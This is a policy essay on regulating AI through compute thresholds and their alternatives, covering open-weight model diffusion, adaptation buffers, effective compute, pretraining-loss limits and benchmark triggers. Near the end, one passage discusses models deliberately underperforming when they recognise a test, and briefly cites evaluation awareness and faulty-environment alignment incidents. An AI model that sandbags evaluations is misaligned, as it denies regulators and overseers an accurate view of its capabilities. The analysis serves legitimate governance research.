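An open-weight model that trails the leaders would contradict the claim that new dangers appear first at the frontier only if it had a dangerous ability that no leading closed model already had. Known incidents mostly fit the claim. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a spying campaign run almost entirely by AI, which Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and attacks in August on several government bodies in an Asian country, reportedly by Chinese actors. The spying campaign and the break-in both involved models from leading American developers. But Booz Allen is a consultancy with an interest in the subject, and the record is biased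 because nobody can watch what people do with a downloaded model.

Whether most of the danger is at the frontier depends on who can use a model as well as what it can do. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor them and block abuse. Attackers can instead take an open-weight model that is a few months behind, remove its safety training and fine-tune it for hacking. In the spying campaign, however, the attackers did use a closed model, though Anthropic noticed them.

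A weaker model can also be dangerous when others have already done part of the work. Software makers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an open-weight model could turn such fixes into working attacks during the delay. The fix shows roughly where the flaw is, so the attacker does not need a model that can find it unaided.

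The claim that regulating the frontier is enough is the easiest of the three to refute. A single model that could cause a catastrophe but fell below the threshold would disprove it, even if a larger model had the same ability first. On present evidence, Kimi K3 does not refute the claim, since breaking into small, poorly defended company networks is far less serious than causing fifty casualties or a billion dollars of damage. It is unclear whether the claim will hold once abilities now found only at the frontier reach models that the threshold does not cover.

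### How abilities spread while leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with a simple model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts that money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance p. Chips get cheaper and methods improve, so the same money buys more performance each year. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

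Rising efficiency lets more developers afford any given level of performance (the access effect) and lets the biggest spenders reach higher levels than before (the performance effect). If a large company, a smaller one and an individual each have a fixed budget, the large company will produce a new ability first, followed by the smaller company and then the individual. By the time the individual can produce it, the large company's models can do much more. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Their argument supports the claim that new dangers appear first at the frontier, but it does not show that frontier rules are enough.

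In the basic model, every developer benefits equally from better methods, so a developer with a fifth of the leader's compute would trail by about 11 months if efficiency grew sixfold a year. Pilz and colleagues expected the real gap to be wider, because leaders keep their best methods secret and increase their spending fastest. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. If the compute estimates are roughly right, Moonshot has caught up much faster than the basic model predicts, whether through its own research or by learning from closed models.

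Pilz and colleagues also assume at first that people can use only models they have trained themselves. But once a model's weights are published, even the person who would have waited longest for a new capability gets it on the same day as everyone else. Pilz and colleagues therefore advise developers to give the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers.

If a danger requires only a fixed level of ability, the leaders' continuing advantage may do little to reduce it. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen does not become safer when a better one exists, unless defenders can use the better one to prevent the harm. Pilz and colleagues think this defense could work in cybersecurity, where an advanced model might find flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models. In biology, even a very good protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic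 agent designed with a slightly weaker one.

The lead itself may also shrink. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a strategic model in which returns to scale diminish, so the relative advantage of very large models falls over time and developers with little money or compute end up close to the frontier. If that happens, restricting total training compute would not keep frontier abilities scarce. But the prediction is about relative performance, and a small remaining lead could still matter a great deal when attackers and defenders compete directly.

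### Many users with a small chance of causing harm

The spread of an ability increases the number of people who could misuse it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with its newest model within a year. Each user of an older open-weight model has a chance of only 1 in 100,000. If N users act independently, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

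1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N

The chance that the group causes a catastrophe is 1 per cent for 1,000 users, 9.5 per cent for 10,000 and 63 per cent for 100,000. Above about 5,100 users, the group is more likely than the developer to cause one.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that users' chances are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance that the model can help with a catastrophe at all. If it can, each user's chance is 1 in 10,000, and if it cannot, the chance is zero. Each user's overall chance is still 1 in 100,000, but the group's chance is now 6.3 per cent with 10,000 users and cannot exceed 10 per cent however many people download the model. Real users share the same model and many of the same obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting hold of a pathogen.

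Closed models have many users too, but their developers keep more control. If a closed model had 100 times as many users as an open one, but its developer stopped 999 of every 1,000 harmful attempts, the expected number of catastrophes would be a tenth of the open model's. If the developer stopped only half the attempts, the number would be 50 times as high as the open model's. So the number of people using open models weakens the claim that most danger is at the frontier only if closed developers' safeguards work fairly well. The comparison also treats all catastrophes as equally bad, although a developer that lost control of a very capable model might do far more damage than one malicious user.

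### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide spread, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government can watch the largest training runs to learn how fast AI is advancing, but to stop terrorists from making smallpox with AI, it has to restrict an ability that gets cheaper every year.

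Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. California's law combines the two kinds of target, since its trigger is meant to follow the frontier while the harms it aims to prevent are fixed.

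The value of a buffer depends on how long the defence takes to build. Suppose hospitals and power companies need nine months to secure their networks against a new kind of attack. The table shows when they would finish relative to the date the ability to carry out the attack becomes widely available.

| Length of buffer | Work starts when the ability first appears | Work starts 4 months later | Work starts 6 months earlier |
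|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 15 months early | 11 months early | 21 months early |
| 12 months | 3 months early | 1 month late | 9 months early |
| 4 months | 5 months late | 9 months late | 1 month early |

Frontier rules could prevent most of the harm with a buffer of 24 months, even though the ability later spread to everyone. With a 12-month buffer, they would work only if defenders reacted quickly. With a four-month buffer, defenders who waited for the ability to appear would leave the networks exposed for at least five months. If the buffer matched the six-to-seven-month lag that Barry measured in hacking, a nine-month defence would finish two or three months late.

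Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can hold back open releases of new abilities for a time, so that the buffer ends later, and researchers can forecast specific dangers, so that it starts earlier. Some forecasting is possible. According to *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, researchers predicted in early 2025 that scores on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 to 87 per cent within a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored about 80 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93. But it is easier to extrapolate a test score than to predict when a model will become useful for a particular attack. Developers may also overlook a dangerous ability until after release, as Pilz and colleagues warn, and by then some of the buffer has gone.

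### How defenders used the buffer in 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair flaws before malicious hackers had a comparable model. Just Security, an online policy journal, reports that the programme began with 11 founding partners, including Amazon Web Services and Apple, and that OpenAI ran a similar one. But at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. If open-weight models trailed in hacking ability by their usual lag, defenders had until about October or November before one caught up.

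They did not use the time very well. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that the new models helped people find more flaws, and find them faster, but that repairs did not speed up to match. This seriously weakens the buffer strategy, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Lee's result adds a further problem, which is that a published fix can help an attacker who has only an open-weight model.

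In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders the danger from open models after a week of critical disclosures in late October that some people called "Black October". Reports that emergency responders were under strain seemed to Lambert to show the system working, with more people and resources going into repairs. That is a fair reading of the disclosures, since researchers report flaws so that others can fix them, but it does not establish that repairs will keep up as more capable models become free to download.

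Experts disagree about which side gains more from this. Saxe points out that defenders outnumber attackers, own far more chips, and can check their software before releasing it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the central risk as defenders failing to keep pace, because attackers have stronger incentives to automate and fewer barriers. It also cites a British government assessment that AI's hacking capabilities are doubling every four months. At that rate, they would grow nearly fivefold during a nine-month defence project. The advantages Saxe lists belong mostly to large software companies, so both views could be right if those companies adapt in time and hospitals do not.

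### Lowering the number, and using it for warning

Legislators can lower a threshold that has started to miss dangerous models, a possibility already raised in the debate over DeepSeek's releases in early 2025. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* called it misleading to suggest that efficient models make compute less important, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek*, denied that they make compute thresholds pointless. If the only problem were that 10^26 is too high for the models of 2026, lowering it would be enough.

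But a threshold meant to catch a fixed ability has to keep falling as methods improve. Barnett warns that training will eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which supports regulation through compute, conceded in 2024 that risky abilities would become increasingly achievable on "ungovernable" hardware, meaning chips other than the specialised ones it proposed to regulate.

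Developers may also come to need less hardware in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how groups could pool computers in different locations, possibly including consumer graphics chips. Post-training suits this particularly well because some of its techniques need little communication between machines. According to the paper, distributed training is also likely to help the leading companies, which could use it to get around limits on local electricity supply. Distributed training therefore threatens the premise that regulators can identify every developer who matters, but not necessarily the premise that the largest companies lead.

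Supporters can also defend a compute threshold as a way to warn officials about abilities that will soon spread. For this purpose, the threshold has to cover only the first developer to reach each new ability, not every dangerous model. A capable open-weight model below the threshold is not a counterexample if a regulated model had the same abilities earlier and its developer reported them.

A closed model that advances the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations is a bigger problem for this defence than an open model that follows it. Anthropic's disclosure suggests such models have probably existed. If one of them were the first with a dangerous ability, the buffer could start without anyone in government knowing. Even a good report has little value unless it reaches the people who have to build protections.

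### Weights that nobody can recall

Lowering a threshold does nothing about weights that are already public. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. The weights of a leading open model, about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it. Even a developer that kept its weights private could not prove that it had deleted every copy, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines.

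Barnett concludes that governments should be able to stop dangerous models from being trained, because training is much easier to restrain than use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) starts from the same fact, comparing weights to encryption software rather than to uranium centrifuges, but warns that closing access would by itself push the problem into places that are harder to see and govern. It recommends building verification mechanisms into chips and holding commercial distributors of open-weight models proportionately liable for foreseeable harm. Liability could reach a domestic company that sells access to a foreign model, but it would hardly deter someone who had downloaded the weights to commit a crime.

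A regulator could still act before release, and the law could require developers to give evaluators more than the 11 days they had with Kimi K3. But the regulator needs authority over the developer, and most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) observes that open models come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese laboratories and that Europe has little influence over them. European law formally covers foreign developers that supply the European market, but a company with few customers there has little to lose by ignoring it.

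Domestic developers are easier to regulate, but regulating them may achieve less. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is about six months behind the closed frontier. If Congress delayed a model like Ergo, attackers could download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. A wider national trigger therefore delays attackers mainly when a domestic model would have been the first open model with a particular ability. American politicians are already arguing about Chinese open models, and *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes the dispute that followed K3's release as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it.

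*The efficiency shock in AI governance* (Alexander, 2026) makes the related argument, summarised by Ansari, that highly capable open-weight models make control through compute partly obsolete, because their users do not depend on a small number of cloud companies. "Partly" is accurate, because governments can still find the companies that carry out the largest training runs, but they have lost much of their control over who uses the results.

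### Defences that need no trigger

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses. A company that sells synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences without defining a frontier model, or knowing which country the customer's AI model came from or how much compute went into it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommends such measures to complement controls on the models themselves, and defines resilience as a society's capacity to adapt.

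In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond aligning models and restricting access to them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions on access gain a few months at most and depend on a single chokepoint that one breakthrough in cheap training could remove.

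Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the internet. When self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars in damage, the response was better browsers and operating systems, faster repairs, and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than limits on who could own a computer. Free automated tools have for years found flaws far faster than people can, and defenders use them routinely. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. They say governments neglect resilience because it requires money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, while giving an order to a few AI companies requires much less.

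The precedent is weaker if the adaptation buffer is now only a few months long, because resilience takes time to build. The early warning that frontier rules can provide would help build it, so the two approaches can complement each other. Resilience may also fail where attack is inherently easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues think governments might then have to restrict the spread of the ability itself, despite the cost and difficulty.

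Toner excludes the loss of human control over AI from the argument about buffers. People have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Loss of control could also occur inside a laboratory before anyone releases the model, so it remains a reason to monitor the frontier even if open-weight models spread within weeks. A compute threshold helps with that monitoring only if the most capable models exceed it.

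## Lowering, indexing or redefining the compute line

If some of the most capable models take fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Legislators could also change the threshold each year, tie it to the largest training run, or adjust the operation count for how efficiently each developer uses compute.

### A lower fixed threshold

Anthropic has proposed an American threshold of 10^25 operations, which David Sacks opposes. It would work the same way as the current 10^26 threshold, but would also cover any of Anthropic's 2026 models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and probably Kimi K3.1 Pro. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish considers it reasonable for a lower threshold to cover more Claude models. The 10^25 threshold would still not cover DeepSeek-R1 or most of the other leading open-weight models.

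A tenfold cut in the threshold increases a regulator's workload by a smaller proportion as time passes. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* puts about 30 public models above 10^25 operations in April 2025 and two above 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 and 81. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore have covered 15 times as many models in 2025, but would only roughly double the number at the end of 2028.

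The effect of lowering the threshold is also temporary. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold cut offsets ln 10 / ln g years of progress. That is 25 months if g is 3 and 15 months if g is 6, after which the legislature would have to lower the threshold again.

Lower thresholds are harder to check from outside. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect computing facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s need almost eight months to perform 10^26 operations but only 23 days to perform 10^25. A cluster a tenth as large could reach 10^25 in the same eight months and might go undetected. However, Koopmanschap and Barten are concerned with violations of international agreements, and a company that sells its models openly has much more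 trouble hiding than a secret government project.

### Falling with efficiency or rising with the leaders

A threshold that moves on a schedule would spare the legislature from voting each time, but it has to move in some direction. To keep covering the same capability, a threshold that starts at T has to fall as methods improve. After t years it should be

T / g^t

To keep covering only the leaders, it has to rise with the largest training runs. If those grow by a factor of h each year, it should be

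T × h^t

The table starts both from 10^26 operations in 2025, the year California enacted SB 53. It uses two of the published estimates of efficiency gains and Epoch AI's estimate that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Year | Same capability, g = 3 | Same capability, g = 6 | Same position relative to the leaders, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2026 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
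| 2027 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^28 |

By 2028 the two kinds of threshold differ by a factor of more than 3,000, even with the slower efficiency gains, and would cover very different companies. Heim and Koessler priced 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. On those figures, if the threshold fell threefold a year, a training run at the 2028 threshold would cost about $800,000, which many start-ups could afford. If the threshold rose with the leaders, the run would cost about $2.6 billion, which hardly any company could afford.

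Whether a compute threshold should fall or rise over time depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to prevent a fixed harm, such as an attack that kills fifty people, the threshold must fall with the compute needed to make a model that can help with the attack. If it is meant to give the government early warning of unprecedented abilities, the threshold should rise, because those abilities are most likely to appear in the leading developers' models and officials have limited time. A fixed threshold would soon serve neither purpose. By 2028, 10^26 operations would be 27 times too high for the first purpose, if g is 3, and 125 times too low for the second.

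A legislature could combine a falling threshold that triggers a light duty, such as notification, with a rising one that triggers outside audits. The falling threshold would eventually cover runs too small and too numerous to supervise. The rising one would miss leaders that advance through better methods instead of more compute. If set at 5 × 10^26 operations, it would exclude most, and perhaps all, of the Claude models released in 2026.

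A formula also depends on rates that nobody knows well. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress is threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. Over three years, the low end of that range would cut the threshold 8-fold and the high end 216-fold. In 2026, the threshold would already be just below the estimated 1.9 × 10^25 operations for Kimi K3.1 Pro if g, the yearly rate of progress, were 6, but above it if g were 3.

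The growth rate of the largest runs may also change. Part of their growth in compute has come from training for longer, with durations increasing about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods, and it expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stop getting longer and developers don't add chips faster, growth would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. A statutory threshold that still rose fivefold a year would be 2.7 times too high after three years.

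A regulator with power to move the threshold can respond to evidence that a formula would leave out, such as Anthropic's disclosure. The European Commission has this power and has so far left 10^25 unchanged. Kumar and Manning note that the US Bureau of Industry and Security had similar power under the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration. But unless the statute defines the threshold's purpose, officials can justify moving it in either direction, and developers planning a run months ahead cannot predict which they will choose.

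### A fraction of the largest run

Kumar and Manning also examine thresholds that depend directly on the largest training run to date. One version covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. It needs no assumed growth rate, and it keeps the number of newly covered models fairly steady from year to year. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35. The number passing a fixed threshold grows every year in their forecast.

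The reason is how developers have divided their compute among models of different sizes. Kumar and Manning found that in 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Gemini Ultra, used 90 per cent of the year's training compute, and those between a tenth and a hundredth as large used under 9 per cent. The pattern was similar in earlier years. If it holds, the compute used for models near the frontier grows about as fast as the largest run does, so it is enough to train roughly the same number of these models each year.

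Grok 4 is the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so a threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10^25. This would newly cover models between 5 × 10^25 and California's threshold of 10^26. But if a developer then trained a model with 1.5 × 10^27 operations, which is Vladimir Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large run in the discussion started by backslashN, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10^26. Some models that California covers today would then be exempt, although nothing about them had changed. A smaller fraction has the same problem. A threshold of one hundredth would now be 5 × 10^24, which would cover DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the larger run would raise it to 1.5 × 10^25 and exempt that model.

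One wasteful company could therefore raise the threshold for all its efficient rivals. A developer planning a run could not be sure whether the law would apply, since a competitor might finish a larger run first. A regulator could reduce both problems by announcing the threshold once a year and continuing to cover every model that had qualified. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, but the figure for Grok 4 is an outside estimate.

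### The forecasts after the 2026 disclosures

Kumar and Manning project, with 90 per cent confidence, that by the end of 2028 there will be 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and 45 to 148 with more than 10^26. They fitted their model to data from 2017 to 2023. They assumed that total computing for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that training released models would take 40 per cent of it in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent afterwards.

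Anthropic's disclosure casts doubt on how developers now spend their compute, though it doesn't affect the older data. Anthropic, a leading company, seems to have kept most of its runs below 10^26 while spending heavily on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If others did the same, the number of models above 10^26 would be more likely to fall in the lower half of Kumar and Manning's range, but one company is weak evidence that others did. Kumar and Manning also say that their medians are biased downward because their database leaves out many less prominent models.

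The forecast for 10^25 is safer because a model whose true figure turns out to be 7 × 10^25 operations instead of 3 × 10^26 drops out of the higher count but stays in the lower one. The disclosure does more damage to what people infer from the forecasts than to the forecasts themselves. A regulator might be able to handle 81 models and still find that they don't include some of the most capable ones.

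### Effective compute

Another repair would adjust the count itself. Effective compute is the number of operations a developer used, multiplied by how efficient its methods are compared with a reference recipe:

E = C × m

If a developer needs only a third as many operations as the reference recipe to reach the same capability, m is 3. A run of 5 × 10^25 operations then counts as 1.5 × 10^26 and passes California's threshold. A developer half as efficient as the reference could use 1.5 × 10^26 operations and still fall below it. The measure would therefore cover efficient developers that the present threshold misses and exempt inefficient ones whose models are less capable than expected for their compute.

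If the regulator gave every developer the same multiplier m and raised it by a factor of g each year, the effect would be the same as dividing the threshold T by g each year, because C × g^t exceeds T exactly when C exceeds T / g^t. Effective compute improves on a falling threshold only if m differs between developers, and a regulator cannot observe those differences.

Testing a claimed value of m directly would be very expensive. To confirm that m is 3 for a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, someone would have to train the reference model with 1.5 × 10^26. Researchers instead compare training recipes in small runs and extrapolate, although many methods help more at large scale. In Davidson's invented mixture-of-experts example, m is 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. A run of 3 × 10^25 would therefore count as either 3.3 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^26, and whether the law applies would depend on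 the scale at which m was measured. Davidson, who is interested in how fast AI could speed up its own development, asks companies to publish their measurements. But a company that faced legal duties above a certain m would have a reason to report a low one.

The regulator would also have to judge training data. Patel and Han could not compare their models by loss on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different data. They used a set of ten tests instead, which gave noisier results. An official who did this would be measuring capability and then converting the result back into operations, when it would be simpler to put the test scores in the statute.

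### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well the finished pretrained model predicts text, so it reflects better methods and data without any estimate of m. In November 2026 Pachocki argued that developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would commit not to cross common limits, based on loss and other measurements, until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki and Kaplan, who replied in December, were discussing how developers might pace their own work. Neither proposed loss as a test of which models a law should cover, although a legislature could use it that way.

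Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November, according to 机器之心. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the company's loss had been falling by about 0.156 per year since February, compared with 0.022 per year before that. At the faster rate, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's range in about two and a half months, instead of almost a year and a half at the earlier rate.

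Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. A legal trigger at that level would likewise have covered GPT-4.5 and missed o3.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. Customers do not pay for low loss, so these changes need not hurt the product. A developer that wanted a worse score on a broad capability index would have to weaken its product or lie about it, and auditors could detect a lie more easily than these changes.

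Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite, because loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct text, and that probability would be zero whenever the text contained a Z. Auditors would notice this trick, but they would find it harder to judge a company that had changed its training objective for ordinary technical reasons. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is still harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, unless a developer sabotages it.

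Even if companies report their models' loss honestly, the figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and OpenAI employees said such adjustments are not hard. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test text.

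Kaplan's third objection is that developers would probably respond to a limit by applying more intense reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models, and might even move ordinary text prediction into that stage. Such training amplifies any error in scoring, and an error could occur in any of the thousands of reinforcement learning environments Anthropic uses. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments. Kaplan accepts that models with lower loss carry a risk too, since OpenAI has found that they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to inspect. But Kaplan expects the models that monitor them to improve as well, and considers unrestrained reinforcement learning the greater danger.

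Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on loss as part of a wider scheme. Their main worry is that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, and could catch up very quickly if the limit ended or someone stole the methods. That worry matters much less for a legal trigger, which adds duties without stopping the run. Companies would still have an incentive to manipulate the measure, but a weaker one because the stakes would be lower.

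A legal trigger based on loss would also come later than one based on compute, because a developer can calculate its operations from a training plan but can only forecast the loss until pretraining ends. A legislature would still have to choose a number without knowing which capabilities it corresponded to. Pachocki does not know which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which ones would appear at any point on the scale.

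## Triggers based on capability, company size, reach and use

All the fixes to the compute threshold still select models by the work that went into training them. A legislature could instead select models by their abilities, company size, number of users or intended use. Each of these triggers would cover some models that a threshold of 10^26 operations misses, and miss others.

### The tests in California's statute

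California law already sets criteria for judging such proposals. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law), the Department of Technology must consider three things when it reviews the law's definitions: whether developers can tell before training or deploying a model if the law will apply, whether the determination is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department must also consider the views of academics, companies and open-source developers, and must align with any definition in federal law that fits the purposes of the Californian act. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25 operations, the department would probably have to recommend the same one.

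A trigger could pass all three of these tests and still have nothing to do with danger. The comparison therefore needs a fourth test of whether the trigger covers a dangerous model trained with little compute. The California Department of Technology can consider this, because the statute also requires it to assess recent evidence. But it accepted public comments only until the end of May 2026, six months before Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its models had used.

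Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they train it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that European developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pretraining. At that point there is no model to test, so any trigger that depends on a model's abilities or its users must come later.

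### Scores on general benchmarks

The AI Act already allows the European Commission to classify models by capability, but the Commission has not adopted benchmarks for doing so. In October 2025 its science service, the Joint Research Centre, published six studies by outside experts on how to apply this part of the Act (European Commission, 2025). The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

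One of the six, by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, describes a complete capability trigger. It combines several benchmark scores into one number and compares the result with that of a reference model. To choose the weights, the researchers tested 33 models on four benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. This gave

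index = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × H + 1.98 × P − 5.25

M is the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and G is the share on GPQA-diamond, a set of very hard science questions. H is the share on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test, and P is the share on HumanEval, a programming test. The researchers' example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, so a model would need an index of at least 0.99 to count as having high-impact capabilities.

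| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH, level 5 | HumanEval | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

DeepSeek-V3 is well above the line and Llama 3.1 405B is below it, although Llama took about eleven times as much compute to train. The European compute threshold has the opposite result, covering Llama but not DeepSeek-V3.

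The result depends heavily on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and say that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. The preview version of o1 scored 2.79. If that were the threshold, DeepSeek-V3 would fall below it, and o3-mini would be the only other model of the 33 to remain above it. The regulator would have to choose again every six months, because leading models soon score close to 100 per cent on any benchmark.

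Testing would cost little compared with training. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that each benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take a skilled person no more than three days. They propose six benchmarks, so a full assessment should require at most about $6,000 and 18 working days, whereas Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations costs $7 million. Weak models would not need the full assessment, because a model scoring below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro would be exempt at once and the next stage would exempt models that did badly on the science and mathematics questions.

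### When a low score is wrong

DeepSeek-R1 shows how such a procedure can fail. R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with further reinforcement learning, and it is clearly the stronger of the two on Epoch AI's index. In this study it came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Its 49.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro would have exempted it at the first stage, and nobody would have run the other tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that this was a proof of concept with known faults. A regulator would probably notice such an absurd result for a famous model, but might not for an obscure one.

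Researchers call this under-elicitation, meaning that a test fails to show what a model can do. A company can also cause it deliberately. It might train its model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks, or give it poor tools during tests of agent tasks. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions and let the regulator's own result replace the company's if it was much better. They also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers read them. That is a reasonable deterrent for a company selling a flagship model, but a weak one for a developer whose users already know how good the model is.

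These measures are designed for cheating by the company, but a model that recognises a test might hold back without being asked to. It would probably recognise the regulator's repeat of the test too, especially if the questions were public. Anthropic found the most awareness of being tested in Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. There is little evidence that models deliberately fail ordinary knowledge questions, so holding back is a greater worry for tests of dangerous behaviour than for a general index.

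In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, equivalent to roughly four months of progress at the frontier, so a legal line drawn among them would separate models that hardly differ. A single number averaged over all subjects could also miss a model that was unusually strong in the one subject that mattered. Claude models, for example, did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that used images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

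A general index does badly on advance knowledge, since a developer can only forecast a model's score before training. It is fairly simple once the regulator has published the procedure. Outsiders can verify a score more easily than a compute figure, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the evaluation. If the model is open-weight, they need only enough hardware. The index also passes the fourth test if the cheap model is a capable general one.

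### Tests for a particular danger

The trigger could instead be a dangerous ability, such as being able to give expert-level help with a biological weapon. This would be closest to the law's purpose, because the standard would stay fixed as the best models improved.

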